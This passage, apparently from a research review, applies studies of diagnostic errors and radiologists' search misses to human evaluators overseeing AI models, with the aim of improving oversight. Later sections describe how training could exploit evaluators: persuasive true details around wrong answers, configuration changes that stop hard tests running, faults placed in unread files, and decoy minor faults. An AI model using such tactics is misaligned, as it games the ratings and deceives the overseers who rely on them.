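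Ly and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients and compared visits to the same doctor. They found that doctors tested 8.8% of patients for an embolism when the note mentioned heart failure and 13.4% when it did not. When the note mentioned heart failure, doctors who did test took 15.5 minutes longer to do so, and fewer embolisms were diagnosed during the visit (0.08% against 0.23%). Yet within 30 days, about the same share of patients in both groups had a diagnosed embolism (1.2% and 1.1%). The mention of heart failure apparently delayed the diagnosis without indicating a lower risk.

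Patients whose notes mentioned heart failure had more severe heart failure and fewer of the known risk factors for an embolism, and they may have told the doctor directly that their heart was the problem, so the note may not be the only reason doctors tested them less. The 30-day figures are also imprecise enough that embolisms could have been about a fifth rarer in this group, which might justify some of the drop in testing. But testing fell by a third, so the note probably influenced doctors more than it should have.

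### Bias, missing knowledge or sound reasoning

Researchers disagree about why an early clue has this effect. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman attributed such errors to mental shortcuts that people use because their working memory is limited, and he doubted that education could do much about them. Case reviews seem to support him. One review of 100 diagnostic errors attributed only about 3% to missing knowledge and most of the others to faulty reasoning. But such reviews are hard to interpret, because a doctor who doesn't know that a disease can appear in an unusual form will also seem to have reasoned badly. Reviewers asked to identify the biases in a case also could not agree on which ones were present.

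Al Essa and colleagues think the underlying problem is a lack of knowledge about which findings distinguish look-alike diseases. The best support comes from two earlier experiments by overlapping teams. In *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* (2020), Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues showed 62 trainee hospital doctors cases of certain diseases, which made those diseases come to mind easily. The doctors then diagnosed new cases, four of which resembled the earlier ones but had different causes. Finally, they took a rapid test of which findings go with which disease. Across the four look-alike cases, the half who scored higher on the test wrongly gave the earlier disease as the diagnosis 0.35 times on average, compared with 0.97 times for the other half. Both groups took the same amount of time, so longer thinking does not explain the difference.

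Both groups spent about four seconds longer on the misleading cases than on the others. This is the opposite of what Al Essa and colleagues found, although the misleading information came from an earlier case rather than the one under diagnosis. Looking more briefly is apparently one way to reach the wrong answer, but people can also reach it after hesitating.

The other experiment tested whether teaching the missing knowledge helps. In *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020) gave 91 doctors in Brazil a two-hour exercise on diseases that cause either jaundice or chronic diarrhoea. The doctors listed the findings for and against each possible diagnosis, then compared their lists with those of experts. A week later the researchers tried to bias them towards one disease. On the cases that resembled it, doctors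 who had studied the relevant group of diseases scored 0.40 out of 1, and those who had studied the other group scored 0.24. When the researchers had not tried to bias them, the exercise made no significant difference. This is good evidence that specific knowledge protects against a misleading suggestion, at least for a week and on written cases.

Norman (2026) offers a third explanation in *The stories the data can tell*, a commentary on the study by Al Essa and colleagues. In this explanation, the student treats a distracting feature as another fact about the patient. Under Bayes' rule, a reasoner starts with how common each disease is, then adjusts the odds by how much more often each finding occurs with one disease than with another. Earlier surgery for prostate cancer does make recurrent cancer more likely, so a perfectly rational student would also move towards that diagnosis. Norman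 used an AI model to work through the cirrhosis case in this way and got the same kind of shift. Bayesian reasoning doesn't explain the difference between early and late clues, because the order of the facts doesn't affect the result. His calculation covers only one case and doesn't establish whether the students shifted by the right amount.

These views lead to different predictions about evaluators who know less than the model:

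- If hasty thinking is the cause, evaluators should catch more errors when they have plenty of time and a reason to be careful.
- If missing knowledge is the cause, extra time should help only those who can learn what separates a correct answer from a convincing wrong one.
- If evaluators are reasoning as Norman suggests, they should lean towards the answer of a model that is usually right, and most of their mistakes will be the model's mistakes.

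An evaluator who fits the last prediction may be reasoning well but is a poor check on the model. Someone who accepts every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time will also be right 90% of the time, but will catch none of the model's errors.

### Twenty minutes of research

In *Confirmation Bias*, the most direct test on evaluators, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers in the UK 48 questions each over several weeks. The questions, each with two possible answers, covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. For one question, the freelancers had to pick the better of two translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", which differed by a single word. Experts had written or adapted the questions so that nobody could find the answers by searching for the exact wording.

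For each question, participants first used a slider to rate how likely each answer was. They then saw an answer with an explanation from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and moved the slider again. The researchers had told them that the model was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right on 75% of the questions. Participants then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, and gave a final probability. Half of them also received a list of the same model's suggestions for what to check.

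Participants who saw only the model's answer were right 74% of the time, and those who also received the suggestions were right 73% of the time. After about 1,700 hours of research between them, neither group did better than if it had accepted every answer. The research did help participants discriminate a little, since their confidence in the model's answer rose less when the answer was wrong than when it was right. But on average, it still rose when the answer was wrong.

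Participants' explanations suggest why. One found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right. That inference is reasonable only if the search would probably have turned up a contradiction had there been one. Another could not work out a legal question and leaned towards the model's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct", which is a reasonable use of the model's track record.

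Evaluators who weigh their evidence correctly should not, on average, become more confident in wrong answers. Suppose an evaluator starts out 75% confident in each answer, and research exposes 40% of wrong answers but never casts doubt on a right one. Confidence should rise to 83% when the evaluator finds nothing wrong, including for the wrong answers that research misses, and fall to zero for those it exposes. Average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to 50%. Less effective research would produce a smaller fall, but not a rise. The participants did become more confident in wrong answers, which suggests that they gave supporting details too much weight. However, the model gave only 12 wrong answers, and a few unusually misleading ones could have had the same effect.

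Stronger incentives and more time did not solve the problem. *Confirmation bias* (2025), the longer version of the paper, reports that the last 39 participants earned an extra $15 for each correct answer and could spend more than 20 minutes on a question. Few took the extra time, and their confidence in wrong answers also rose. This counts against the idea that people would catch the errors if they tried harder. It fits better with the idea that they lacked the necessary knowledge, but participants who said they had experience in law, medicine or invented languages did not do significantly better. However, self-reported experience is a much cruder measure than the test of specific knowledge that Mamede and colleagues used.

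The model's suggestions for what to check did not help either. On questions the model got wrong, experts judged only 39% of its suggestions likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer. Among the first 67 participants, those who received suggestions did slightly worse than those who did not (72% against 74%). Someone who checks an answer by following its author's advice is likely to look where the author was already confident.

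Recchia and colleagues also gave the questions to ten people who never saw the model's answers. They averaged 73% accuracy, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 among those who saw the model's answers without suggestions. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 main participants, and two scored 50% and 58%. This difference in spread would be expected if most people who see an answer adopt it, because they then make the same mistakes. But the group was tiny, and the researchers did not assign people to it at random.

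Everyone in the randomised groups saw the model's answer first, so the experiment cannot show how much of the problem came from seeing it first. Recchia and colleagues note that they tested only simple methods and two-option questions, and that the bias may be weaker when experts judge or when answers are easier to check. They say their results provide little evidence about whether scalable oversight can work in general.

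### When deference looks like oversight

Earlier research had been more encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model did alone. They suggested that cross-examining the model had helped.

Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and found a different pattern. On factual multiple-choice questions, participants who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, while those who answered incorrectly had sent 5.6. Participants did best when they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

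A person can score well with that strategy without being able to detect the model's errors. Suppose the person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the model is right on 70% of questions, whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they will score 79%. But if the model knows everything the person does, they will score only 70%, the same as the model alone. The benefit therefore shrinks as models learn more of what people know.

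The transcripts don't prove that people used this strategy. Harder questions probably led to both longer conversations and more mistakes, which would produce the same correlation. The strategy also doesn't explain the other half of the original experiment, in which people answered questions about long stories they didn't have time to read in full. The number of messages had no clear relationship with accuracy in that half, and participants may really have combined their own skills with the model's.

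### How training could exploit a first impression

The error passes the first test of exploitability because it depends partly on how an answer is written. A model can learn to state a conclusion fluently at the start and follow it with supporting detail. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants became more confident whenever they confirmed any of the model's claims, so a model could earn approval by surrounding a wrong conclusion with true statements that are easy to look up. Wen and colleagues found that training on a flawed reward can make the arguments for wrong answers more convincing.

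Evaluators also make the same error as one another, since everyone who rates an answer sees the same opening and details. Accuracy varied little among people who saw GPT-4's answers, which also suggests that they shared errors. Checking doesn't necessarily correct the error. In this experiment, participants checked by doing their own research, which made them more confident in the wrong answers.

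More persuasive models seem to make this problem worse. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues in which a model had to argue for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger models, and their accuracy fell as a result. However, nobody trained those models on the judges' first impressions, and Recchia and colleagues did not train a model on their participants' ratings. It is therefore still a prediction, though a well-supported one, that such training would increase this error.

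Trust in the model's track record is harder to exploit when evaluators compare two answers from the same model, because believing the model is usually right doesn't favour either answer. The danger in such comparisons comes from the order and detail within each answer, which the model controls.

Training a model can also make an evaluator's previously sensible habit unreliable. Amoretti and Lalumera argue that mental shortcuts work well in some settings and badly in others. A doctor's shortcut of quickly sending a patient with a characteristic heart trace to the coronary unit works because the trace reliably indicates a heart attack. Fluency and detail may likewise be good signs of a correct answer until a model learns to produce them whether or not its answer is correct.

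### Judging before seeing the answer

One remedy is to have evaluators record their own judgement before they see the model's, but medical experiments suggest that this makes people more independent, not necessarily more accurate. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for abnormalities in X-rays with help from an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether its advice was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. They seem to have raised their criterion for accepting advice without getting better at telling good advice from bad.

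Making a judgement first does not remove the influence of the AI's answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes pathologists who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, both independently and with an AI's suggestion. On average, their final estimates were about halfway between their own figure and the AI's. They moved towards the AI's figure whether this made their estimate better or worse, and the effect appeared stronger under time pressure. Moving halfway can help, since averaging two equally good and independent estimates usually reduces error, but it gives a bad suggestion as much influence as a good one.

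In a trial with 70 clinicians, accuracy was similar whether they gave their opinion before or after seeing an AI system's. Everett, Bunning and Chen's *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* compared these two ways of working with a system that also combined its own assessment with the clinician's. Clinicians were right 85% of the time when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, compared with 75% when they used conventional resources.

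Recchia and colleagues' participants also recorded a judgement before seeing the model's answer, but they still became more confident in wrong answers. They had done no research at that point and most knew little about the subjects, so their first judgements were probably close to guesses, which gave them little reason to resist a detailed answer. In a preliminary experiment with similar questions, 192 people recruited online were right only 55% of the time before consulting a model, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

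Evaluators might do better if they also did their research before seeing the model's answer. The ten people who never saw the model's answers were right 73% of the time. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the model's, one of them would have disagreed with about 9 of its 12 wrong answers and about 10 of its 36 right ones. Someone would then have had to recheck those 19 questions instead of all 48. This estimate is optimistic, because questions that are hard for a model are often hard for people too, but it shows what may be lost when evaluators begin their research with an answer already in mind. A direct test would randomly assign evaluators to see the model's answer either before or after their research.

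Another option is to show evaluators the case against the model's answer. In the preliminary experiment, half of the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it. They moved less towards the answer it had originally favoured, and they were more accurate on the questions it had got wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the other half, but the difference was not significant. The model alone scored 75%. Their stated probabilities also matched the truth less well. The researchers had not planned the comparison on wrong answers, so it needs repeating.

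Ly and colleagues suggest that triage notes should describe a patient's symptoms rather than name a disease. Evaluators could similarly start with only the task, and write tests for a program or look up the relevant court decisions before they see the model's answer. The answer can't influence a judgement made before the evaluator sees it, so training can't exploit that judgement through fluent writing or selective detail. Training can still exploit any changes the evaluator makes to the judgement afterwards. Where a task has a definite answer, developers could record the judgements from before and after, and check whether the changes usually improve accuracy before training on the later judgement.

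## Missing faults that are rare or outside the search

An evaluator can approve a bad program without misunderstanding any of it, by not noticing a bug in line 1,400. Radiologists can miss a small tumour in a large scan in the same way, and researchers have spent decades studying why, mostly by tracking radiologists' eye movements and planting abnormalities in images.

### Where readers look

Eye tracking shows whether a reader who missed a tumour ever looked at it. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, sets out the usual classification. In a search error, the reader's eyes never land on the tumour. In a recognition error, they land on it for less than about half a second. In a decision error, the reader examines the tumour at length but doesn't report it.

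Researchers have traditionally put the shares at about a third each, for bone, breast and lung images alike, but individual estimates vary a good deal. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, attribute more than a third of radiologists' missed cancers to incomplete search. A review by Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, describes a study of chest X-rays in which readers had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. When people search for a letter T among Ls on a screen, they have looked at only about half of the Ts they miss. This may be because radiologists know where in a chest disease tends to appear, whereas the T can be anywhere.

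The boundary between recognition and decision errors is also unreliable, because it depends on a single time cut-off. In one experiment, radiologists described their search aloud, and fewer of their misses turned out to be deliberate rejections than expected from the cut-off.

Search errors may matter more in newer kinds of scan. A chest CT can consist of hundreds of slices that the reader scrolls through. Wolfe's group saw signs that search errors make up a larger share of misses there than in flat images, and Wolfe suggests that readers overestimate how much of the stack they have examined. An agent's log or a large code change is more like a stack of slices than a single X-ray.

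| Type of miss | Radiologist | Evaluator checking code | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search error | Never looks at the tumour | Never opens the file, or never tries the input that triggers the bug | Better coverage |
| Recognition error | Glances at it and moves on | Reads the line without seeing what is wrong | Knowing what such faults look like |
| Decision error | Studies it and calls it harmless | Notices something odd and decides it is fine | A lower criterion |

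In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the students who wrote two or three simple tests per program made a search error in this sense whenever they left out the input on which the program failed. The classification fits code less well than it fits scans. A tumour is in one place, but a program may be faulty because it lacks something, such as a check on who is logged in, and an evaluator can't look at a line that isn't there. An evaluator may also read two conflicting lines in different files without comparing them.

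### Finding one fault and missing the next

Radiologists who find one abnormality become more likely to miss another in the same image. In the 1960s, researchers proposed that radiologists are satisfied by the first finding and stop looking, and the effect is still called "satisfaction of search". According to Adamo and colleagues, it accounts for up to a third of some kinds of reading error.

The standard test uses two copies of an X-ray, one with an artificial nodule added. If readers find the original abnormality less often in that copy, image quality can't be the reason. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, used the same design for a task that requires no medical training. People searched photographs of dense forest for faint, half-transparent faces. Some photographs contained an easy face, some a hard one and some both. Sixty members of the public found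 the hard face 58% of the time when it was alone and 48% of the time when an easy face was also present. Eighteen radiologists, tested at a conference in Vienna, found it 69% of the time when it was alone and 50% of the time with an easy face present.

Participants also stopped searching sooner after finding the easy face. On photographs with a hard face, members of the public searched for an average of 16.5 seconds when they found nothing, but only 12.8 seconds when they found the easy face and missed the hard one. Radiologists stopped about ten seconds sooner after finding the easy face, even counting the time they spent reporting it. People who tended to stop sooner after a first find also missed more of the hard faces, although the correlation was modest (−0.32). Hollingworth and colleagues had asked everyone to average no more than 30 seconds per photograph, because radiologists work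 under time pressure, and this may have encouraged early stopping. The study also had fewer than half the radiologists it needed for a reliable test, so the larger sample of the public is better evidence.

Other experiments suggest that early stopping is not the whole explanation. In an early study of chest X-rays, radiologists spent as long on images with two abnormalities as on images with one, and still missed more. Finding one target may instead make people look for similar ones, or take up attention and memory they need to find the next. People miss fewer second targets when the two targets look alike, which supports the first idea, and when the first target disappears from the screen once found, which supports the second. Adamo and colleagues conclude that each theory has some support but none explains all the results.

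The effect on radiologists has changed. *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015* (Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues, 2015) repeated the classic experiment with digital images instead of film. Twenty radiologists read 64 chest X-rays twice, once with an added nodule and once without. The nodule had no detectable effect on how long they looked or how well they distinguished diseased from healthy images (d′ in signal detection theory), but it made them more reluctant to report anything else (a higher criterion). When Berbaum and colleagues reanalysed the old film studies, they found the same reluctance. They also found a loss of accuracy that had since disappeared, and they don't know why.

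Some of the effect in letter-search experiments was an artefact of how researchers counted trials. They often included only those in which people found the easy target first. This excludes trials in which the hard target happened to be conspicuous enough to find first, so the remaining hard targets are harder than average. Correcting for this in one data set reduced the test statistic by about two-fifths but left a clear effect. Hollingworth and colleagues made the same kind of correction and calculated that, without satisfaction of search, their participants from the public should have found 55% of the hard faces after finding an easy one. The participants found 46%.

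Most remedies have had disappointing results. Radiologists who followed a spoken checklist were still reluctant to report further abnormalities, according to *The influence of a vocalized checklist on detection of multiple abnormalities*. Berbaum and Caldwell found in *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search* that computer prompts that marked the added nodule with no false alarms did not help either. In letter searches, ending the search at the first find and showing the same display again later without that target did work. People then found the remaining target as often as if it had always been alone.

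Evaluators could easily copy that procedure. The letter-search result suggests that after an agent fixes a reported bug, they could treat the repaired program as a new one and reread all of it, preferably later. The usual temptation is to check only the lines that changed.

Stopping early can make sense for the searcher. Wolfe compares it to picking berries. A picker who wants the most berries per hour should leave a bush once berries come more slowly there than the average for the field, even though some remain. An evaluator who earns a fixed fee per output, or a bonus for each fault, has a similar reason to move on after finding one easy fault. Paying evaluators for their time, or for the most serious fault they find in each output, would weaken that reason.

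### A gorilla in the scan

People can also miss something large because they are looking for something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration, viewers following a ball game on video often failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through it. Wolfe and two colleagues pasted a picture of a gorilla across five slices of a chest CT and asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules, which are small, round and white. Only four reported the gorilla, which was large, irregular and black.

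A gorilla is not a medical finding, and the experiment recorded only what the radiologists reported, which may differ from what they saw. But radiologists are expected to mention unrelated problems they find, such as a broken rib in a scan for lung cancer, and their training evidently did not make them notice everything unusual.

An evaluator who is asked whether a program gives correct answers may similarly fail to notice that it switches off its own error log. The more precisely the instructions define the search, the less likely people are to see faults outside it. The giveaway file name that Bowkis and colleagues describe is a fault of this kind, since a reviewer checking the logic of a safety test has no reason to read file names closely. A second evaluator with the same instructions would probably overlook it too, but one given a different question, such as "what does this program do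 that nobody asked for?", might notice it.

### The same cancers in the clinic and the laboratory

Only three or four in every 1,000 women who attend breast screening in North America have cancer. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether this rarity itself causes radiologists to miss cancers. They chose 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without. Some of the cancers were found at screening and confirmed by biopsy. Others were visible in hindsight on an earlier mammogram that a radiologist had passed as normal. The women without cancer had shown no sign of it for at least two more years.

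Over nine months the researchers added these cases, under invented names, to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at a large hospital. Each case went to one radiologist. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an added case. The additions raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, so cancer remained rare. Nine months later, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, where half the cases had cancer.

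| | Clinic, about 1% cancers | Laboratory, 50% cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers | 30% | 12% |
| False alarms | 20% | 27% |
| d′ | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| Criterion | 0.16 | −0.28 |

The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers in the clinic. In the laboratory, seven of those 15 were found by all six radiologists, and each of the other eight by at least one. The cancers were therefore visible, so poor images did not cause the misses. The result also held when Evans and colleagues left out any case that the same radiologist had seen before.

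The last two rows of the table, d′ and the criterion, are calculated from the first two, and both changed in the clinic. The radiologists required more evidence there before reporting a cancer, and they also seem to have been worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue. If they had kept their laboratory d′ and only become cautious enough to bring false alarms down to 20%, they would have missed 17% of the cancers. The rest of the increase, from 17% to 30%, corresponds to the fall in d′.

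However, the fall in d′ is much less certain than the rise in the criterion. Each case had only one reading in the clinic, so the 20% false-alarm rate comes from only ten false alarms, and Evans and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between 20% and 27%. Assuming the readings are independent, the change in criterion is almost three times its standard error, but the change in d′ is about 1.4 times, which chance could easily produce.

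A more serious problem is that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than how rare cancer was. In the clinic, reporting a cancer meant calling a woman back for more tests, whereas a false alarm in the laboratory had no consequences. That alone could have made the radiologists more willing to report cancer in the laboratory. Evans and colleagues reply that motivation should have been higher with patients who seemed real, but this addresses only the radiologists' effort. They also explain that nobody can run the perfect experiment, because radiologists would notice at once if a tenth of their screening patients had cancer, and a laboratory test with cancer in 1% of cases would require thousands of healthy mammograms.

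### What rarity does to judgement

Experiments on simpler images can change the share of images that contain targets while keeping everything else the same. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between searches with targets in 40% to 60% of images and searches with targets in 1% to 30%. When targets were rare, people's criterion rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, with no reliable change in d′. Professionals were about as susceptible as novices. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, so the true average may be lower, but almost all found some shift. Rarity therefore probably caused at least part of the rise in the mammogram readers' criterion, but the fall in their d′ remains in doubt.

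A higher criterion is a reasonable response to rarity. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, a judge makes the fewest errors with

criterion = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

where p is the share of faulty cases. With a d′ of 1.79, the best criterion is 0 when half the cases are faulty and 2.57 when 1% are. A radiologist who adopted 2.57 would miss about 95% of cancers and still make fewer errors in total, because there are so many healthy patients to be right about. Real radiologists came nowhere near this. Given their d′ in the clinic, a criterion of 0.16 is the best choice for someone who considers a missed cancer about 80 times as bad as a false alarm.

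Evaluators may have weaker reasons to resist the tendency to miss rare faults. When faults are rare, a company that pays evaluators for accuracy, or compares their verdicts with the majority's, rewards them for approving nearly everything. To avoid this, it would have to score misses and false alarms separately and penalize misses much more heavily.

Feedback complicates the prediction. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion rose more when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which may teach people to expect nothing. Without feedback, the criterion rose less, and in some tasks it fell. People who classify items one at a time may widen a category as true examples become scarce, so that they count increasingly mild cases. Psychologists call this prevalence-induced concept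 change.

Searching long logs for sabotage resembles the task in the search experiments, so evaluators who do it should miss a larger share of sabotage as it becomes rarer. The effect may be smaller than in people who receive constant feedback, because evaluators often don't learn whether they were right. Labeling short answers as harmful or harmless is a classification task, and evaluators who do it might instead begin to label harmless answers as harmful once the harmful ones have disappeared. The two errors would push a model trained on these judgments in opposite directions, because the first leaves sabotage unpenalized and the second penalizes harmless answers.

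Knowing which faults are serious can help people catch them even when they are rare. Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, showed ten radiologists and ten novices 2,000 lung images for up to one second each. A harmless air pocket appeared in 40% of the images, a nodule that can be early cancer in 8%, and an obvious cancer in 2%. Novices missed 7% of the air pockets, 9% of the nodules and 12% of the cancers, but these differences were not statistically significant. Radiologists missed 4.3% of the air pockets but only 1.7% of the nodules and 1.5% of the cancers. The images were deliberately easy, and half of them contained an abnormality, so the radiologists were never searching a set in which almost every image was normal.

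### Slowing down, looking twice and planting targets

Taking longer reduces misses less than one might expect. Peltier and Becker describe an experiment from Wolfe's laboratory that gave people "speeding tickets" when they answered too quickly. People slowed down but missed just as many targets, perhaps because they made up their minds and then waited.

Letting people take back an answer helps with one kind of miss. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found that people used to answering "nothing there" often press the button before they can stop themselves, and know at once that they were wrong. When they could correct their last answer, they caught many of these slips. In harder searches, people still missed rare targets more often than common ones, even when they could correct their answers. An "undo" button is easy to add to a rating interface,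 but it won't help an evaluator who never saw the bug.

Showing people where they have already looked does not reliably help them find rare targets. Peltier and Becker tested this on students searching for the cartoon character Wally (Waldo in the United States) in crowded pictures, 90% of which did not contain him. In the first experiment, a grey layer covered the picture and lifted from each area as the student looked at it. Students found Wally in 76% of the pictures that contained him, compared with 65% without the aid. In the second experiment, each area turned grey after the student had looked at it, and detection fell from 66% to 53%. In a third, areas lit up automatically in reading order, and detection fell from 71% to 59%. Two versions with letters made no difference.

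In the second version, which failed, students who saw an area turn grey went back to it less often (13% of the time, compared with 30%), even though they could have glanced at a crowded area and missed Wally. Many code-review tools have a box for marking a file as viewed. By analogy, this box could help evaluators find files they have not opened, but it could also discourage them from reopening files they have only skimmed.

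Adding a second searcher did not solve the problem in the laboratory, because two people tended to miss the same rare targets. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite an experiment in which a pair did no better than its better member. But a later study by Kunar and colleagues, one of those Caruso and colleagues combined, found that double reading reduced misses, so the question is open.

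Making targets more common has the most consistent effect. In another experiment from Wolfe's laboratory, people searched 1,000 X-rays of luggage without feedback, and 2% of the X-rays contained a target. At intervals the researchers inserted a burst of 40 images, half with targets, and told people after each of these images whether they had been right. With the bursts, people missed no more of the rare targets than of the common ones. They also raised more false alarms, so their d′ did not improve. In later studies of airport screeners and of specialists who examine cervical cells, bursts also improved d′. Chen and Howe note that the benefit wears off within a few dozen images.

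The planted targets also have to be the same kind of thing as the rare target. In the luggage images, frequent tools helped people find a rare tool, but a water bottle that appeared in 44% of the images didn't help them find a gun that appeared in 1%.

Chen and Howe wanted a lasting effect, so they inserted targets continually. In Australian breast screening, two readers examine every mammogram. Chen and Howe proposed having one reader instead and using the time saved for extra images that always contain a tumour, followed by feedback. They tested the idea on volunteers, mostly undergraduates, who looked for a target that appeared in 4% of the real images. The inserted cases raised the share of all images containing the target to 44%. The participants knew that cases were being inserted, as radiologists would have to.

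In a search for a letter T, the new arrangement probably raised both hits and false alarms, and there was weak evidence of a better d′. In a second experiment, the target was a blurred spot that resembled a tumour and was easy to confuse with the background. Hits rose again, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and d′ stayed about the same. The results show that inserted cases mainly make people readier to say "yes". Chen and Howe had hoped to run a clinical trial next but decided they could not recommend one. They compared one reader plus inserted cases with two readers, so inserted cases might still be useful as an addition to double reading.

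Whether the higher detection rate is worth having depends on how much work a false alarm creates and how serious the fault is. Suppose evaluators check 10,000 agent logs, 100 of which contain a fault. If they perform like the radiologists in the clinic, they find 70 of the faults and raise 1,980 false alarms. If they perform like the radiologists in the laboratory, they find 88 and raise 2,673, or about 38 more false alarms for each additional fault found. That is worthwhile if somebody can dismiss a false alarm in five minutes and the fault is an attempt to disable monitoring, but not if the fault is a misleading comment in the code.

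Only remedies that raise d′ avoid the trade-off, and teaching people what normal things look like may be one. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* describes novices who learned to recognise 14 categories of safe object and could then search luggage effectively for threats they had not studied. This may suit evaluators because they can learn what an honest log usually contains, even though they can't list every fault a new model might produce.

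### From images to logs and code

All the experiments above used images, and none of the participants was checking the work of an AI system, so applying the results to evaluators is a prediction. The prediction is strongest for the effect of rarity on the criterion, which researchers have found with letters, luggage, cells and mammograms, and weakest for the exact shares of search, recognition and decision errors.

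If the prediction is right, experiments that show evaluators many faults understate the share of faults people will miss in practice. A quarter of the answers that Recchia and colleagues' freelancers checked were wrong, but an auditor of a well-behaved agent may read hundreds of logs before reaching one with a serious fault.

The automated filters that AISI expects would make harmful actions a larger share of what a person reviews. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and a filter flags 80 of the harmful ones and 1% of the rest. A person then reviews 1,079 actions, of which 7.4% are harmful instead of 0.1%. At that rate, the reviewer's criterion should be less of a problem. But nobody looks at the 20 harmful actions that the filter missed, and these become search errors for the system as a whole. Adding a random sample of unflagged actions to the review would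 reveal some of them, but it would also make harmful actions rarer again in what the reviewer sees.

Researchers could test these predictions more cleanly in software than in radiology, because they can plant a bug in a program and know exactly where it is. They could give the same 50 faulty programs to two groups of evaluators, one in a batch where half the programs are faulty and the other in a batch where 2% are. Both groups would have the same pay, instructions and deadline, which would remove the confound between clinic and laboratory. Researchers could distinguish search errors from other errors by recording which files evaluators opened and which tests they ran. They could then ask about the planted line to find out who had noticed it and let it pass. The sound programs in each batch would let them count false alarms.

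### Which misses training could exploit

When a fault is in a place evaluators don't look, they rate the work as if the fault weren't there. Suppose an agent has to make a failing program pass its tests, and evaluators read the program but seldom open the configuration files. An agent that changes the configuration so that the difficult tests never run will get better ratings than one that tries honestly and fails. The evaluators' error meets all three conditions for exploitability. It depends on something the agent controls, evaluators tend to share it because they skip the same dull files, and nothing later corrects it unless somebody runs the disabled tests.

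Random inspection would make this harder. Suppose evaluators can read a fifth of each output closely and notice 80% of the faults in what they read. If faults are scattered evenly, they will catch 16% of them whether they always read the first fifth or choose a fifth at random. After training, if they always read the first fifth, the remaining faults will be in the other four-fifths, where none are caught. If they choose at random, a fault's position doesn't affect its chance of being caught, so the rate stays near 16%. That rate is still low, so the penalty for a fault would have to be large.

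Training can also teach a model to exploit recognition and decision errors, by making a bad line look ordinary or adding a comment that explains it away. Satisfaction of search is harder to exploit, because the easily found fault is also penalized. In the forest experiment, an easy face lowered detection of the hard one by about ten percentage points, but people found the easy face 95% of the time. If evaluators followed the same pattern, a model would gain from adding a minor, obvious fault to a serious one only if the penalty for the minor fault were less than about a ninth of the penalty for the serious one. If evaluators reject an output for any fault, adding the minor one can only make rejection more likely.

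The effect of rarity depends on how common faults are across the stream of cases, so no single output can produce it to gain an advantage. But it makes training less effective at removing faults. Suppose a fault appears in 1% of outputs and developers train the model only on outputs that evaluators approve. One round would reduce the fault to 0.17% of outputs if evaluators had the radiologists' laboratory error rates, and to 0.38%, more than twice as much, if they had the same radiologists' error rates in the clinic. As training makes faults rarer, it would also further raise the evaluators' criterion for reporting a fault and slow the removal of those that remain.

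Unlike hospitals, developers can choose which cases their evaluators see. They could keep faults common by mixing in outputs from an older, worse model whose mistakes they already know. But the luggage experiments suggest that this may not help if the old model's mistakes are crude and the new model's are subtle, just as including the water bottle did not help searchers find the gun.

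## Overconfidence and the lack of feedback

An evaluator who misses a bug can still limit the damage by admitting doubt. The developer can then ask someone else to check the output, or give the rating less weight in training. But this works only if evaluators are less sure when they are wrong, and studies suggest that doctors are often only slightly less sure when they are wrong than when they are right.

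### Calibration and discrimination

Evaluators are well calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right. For example, 80% of the verdicts they give with 80% confidence should be correct, and if fewer are, they are overconfident. Discrimination is the separate skill of being more confident in correct verdicts than in incorrect ones. Suppose three evaluators each judge 200 outputs and get 140 right.

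| Evaluator | Stated confidence | Verdicts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 70% | 200 | 70% |
| Emil, when surer | 90% | 100 | 90% |
| Emil, when less sure | 50% | 100 | 50% |
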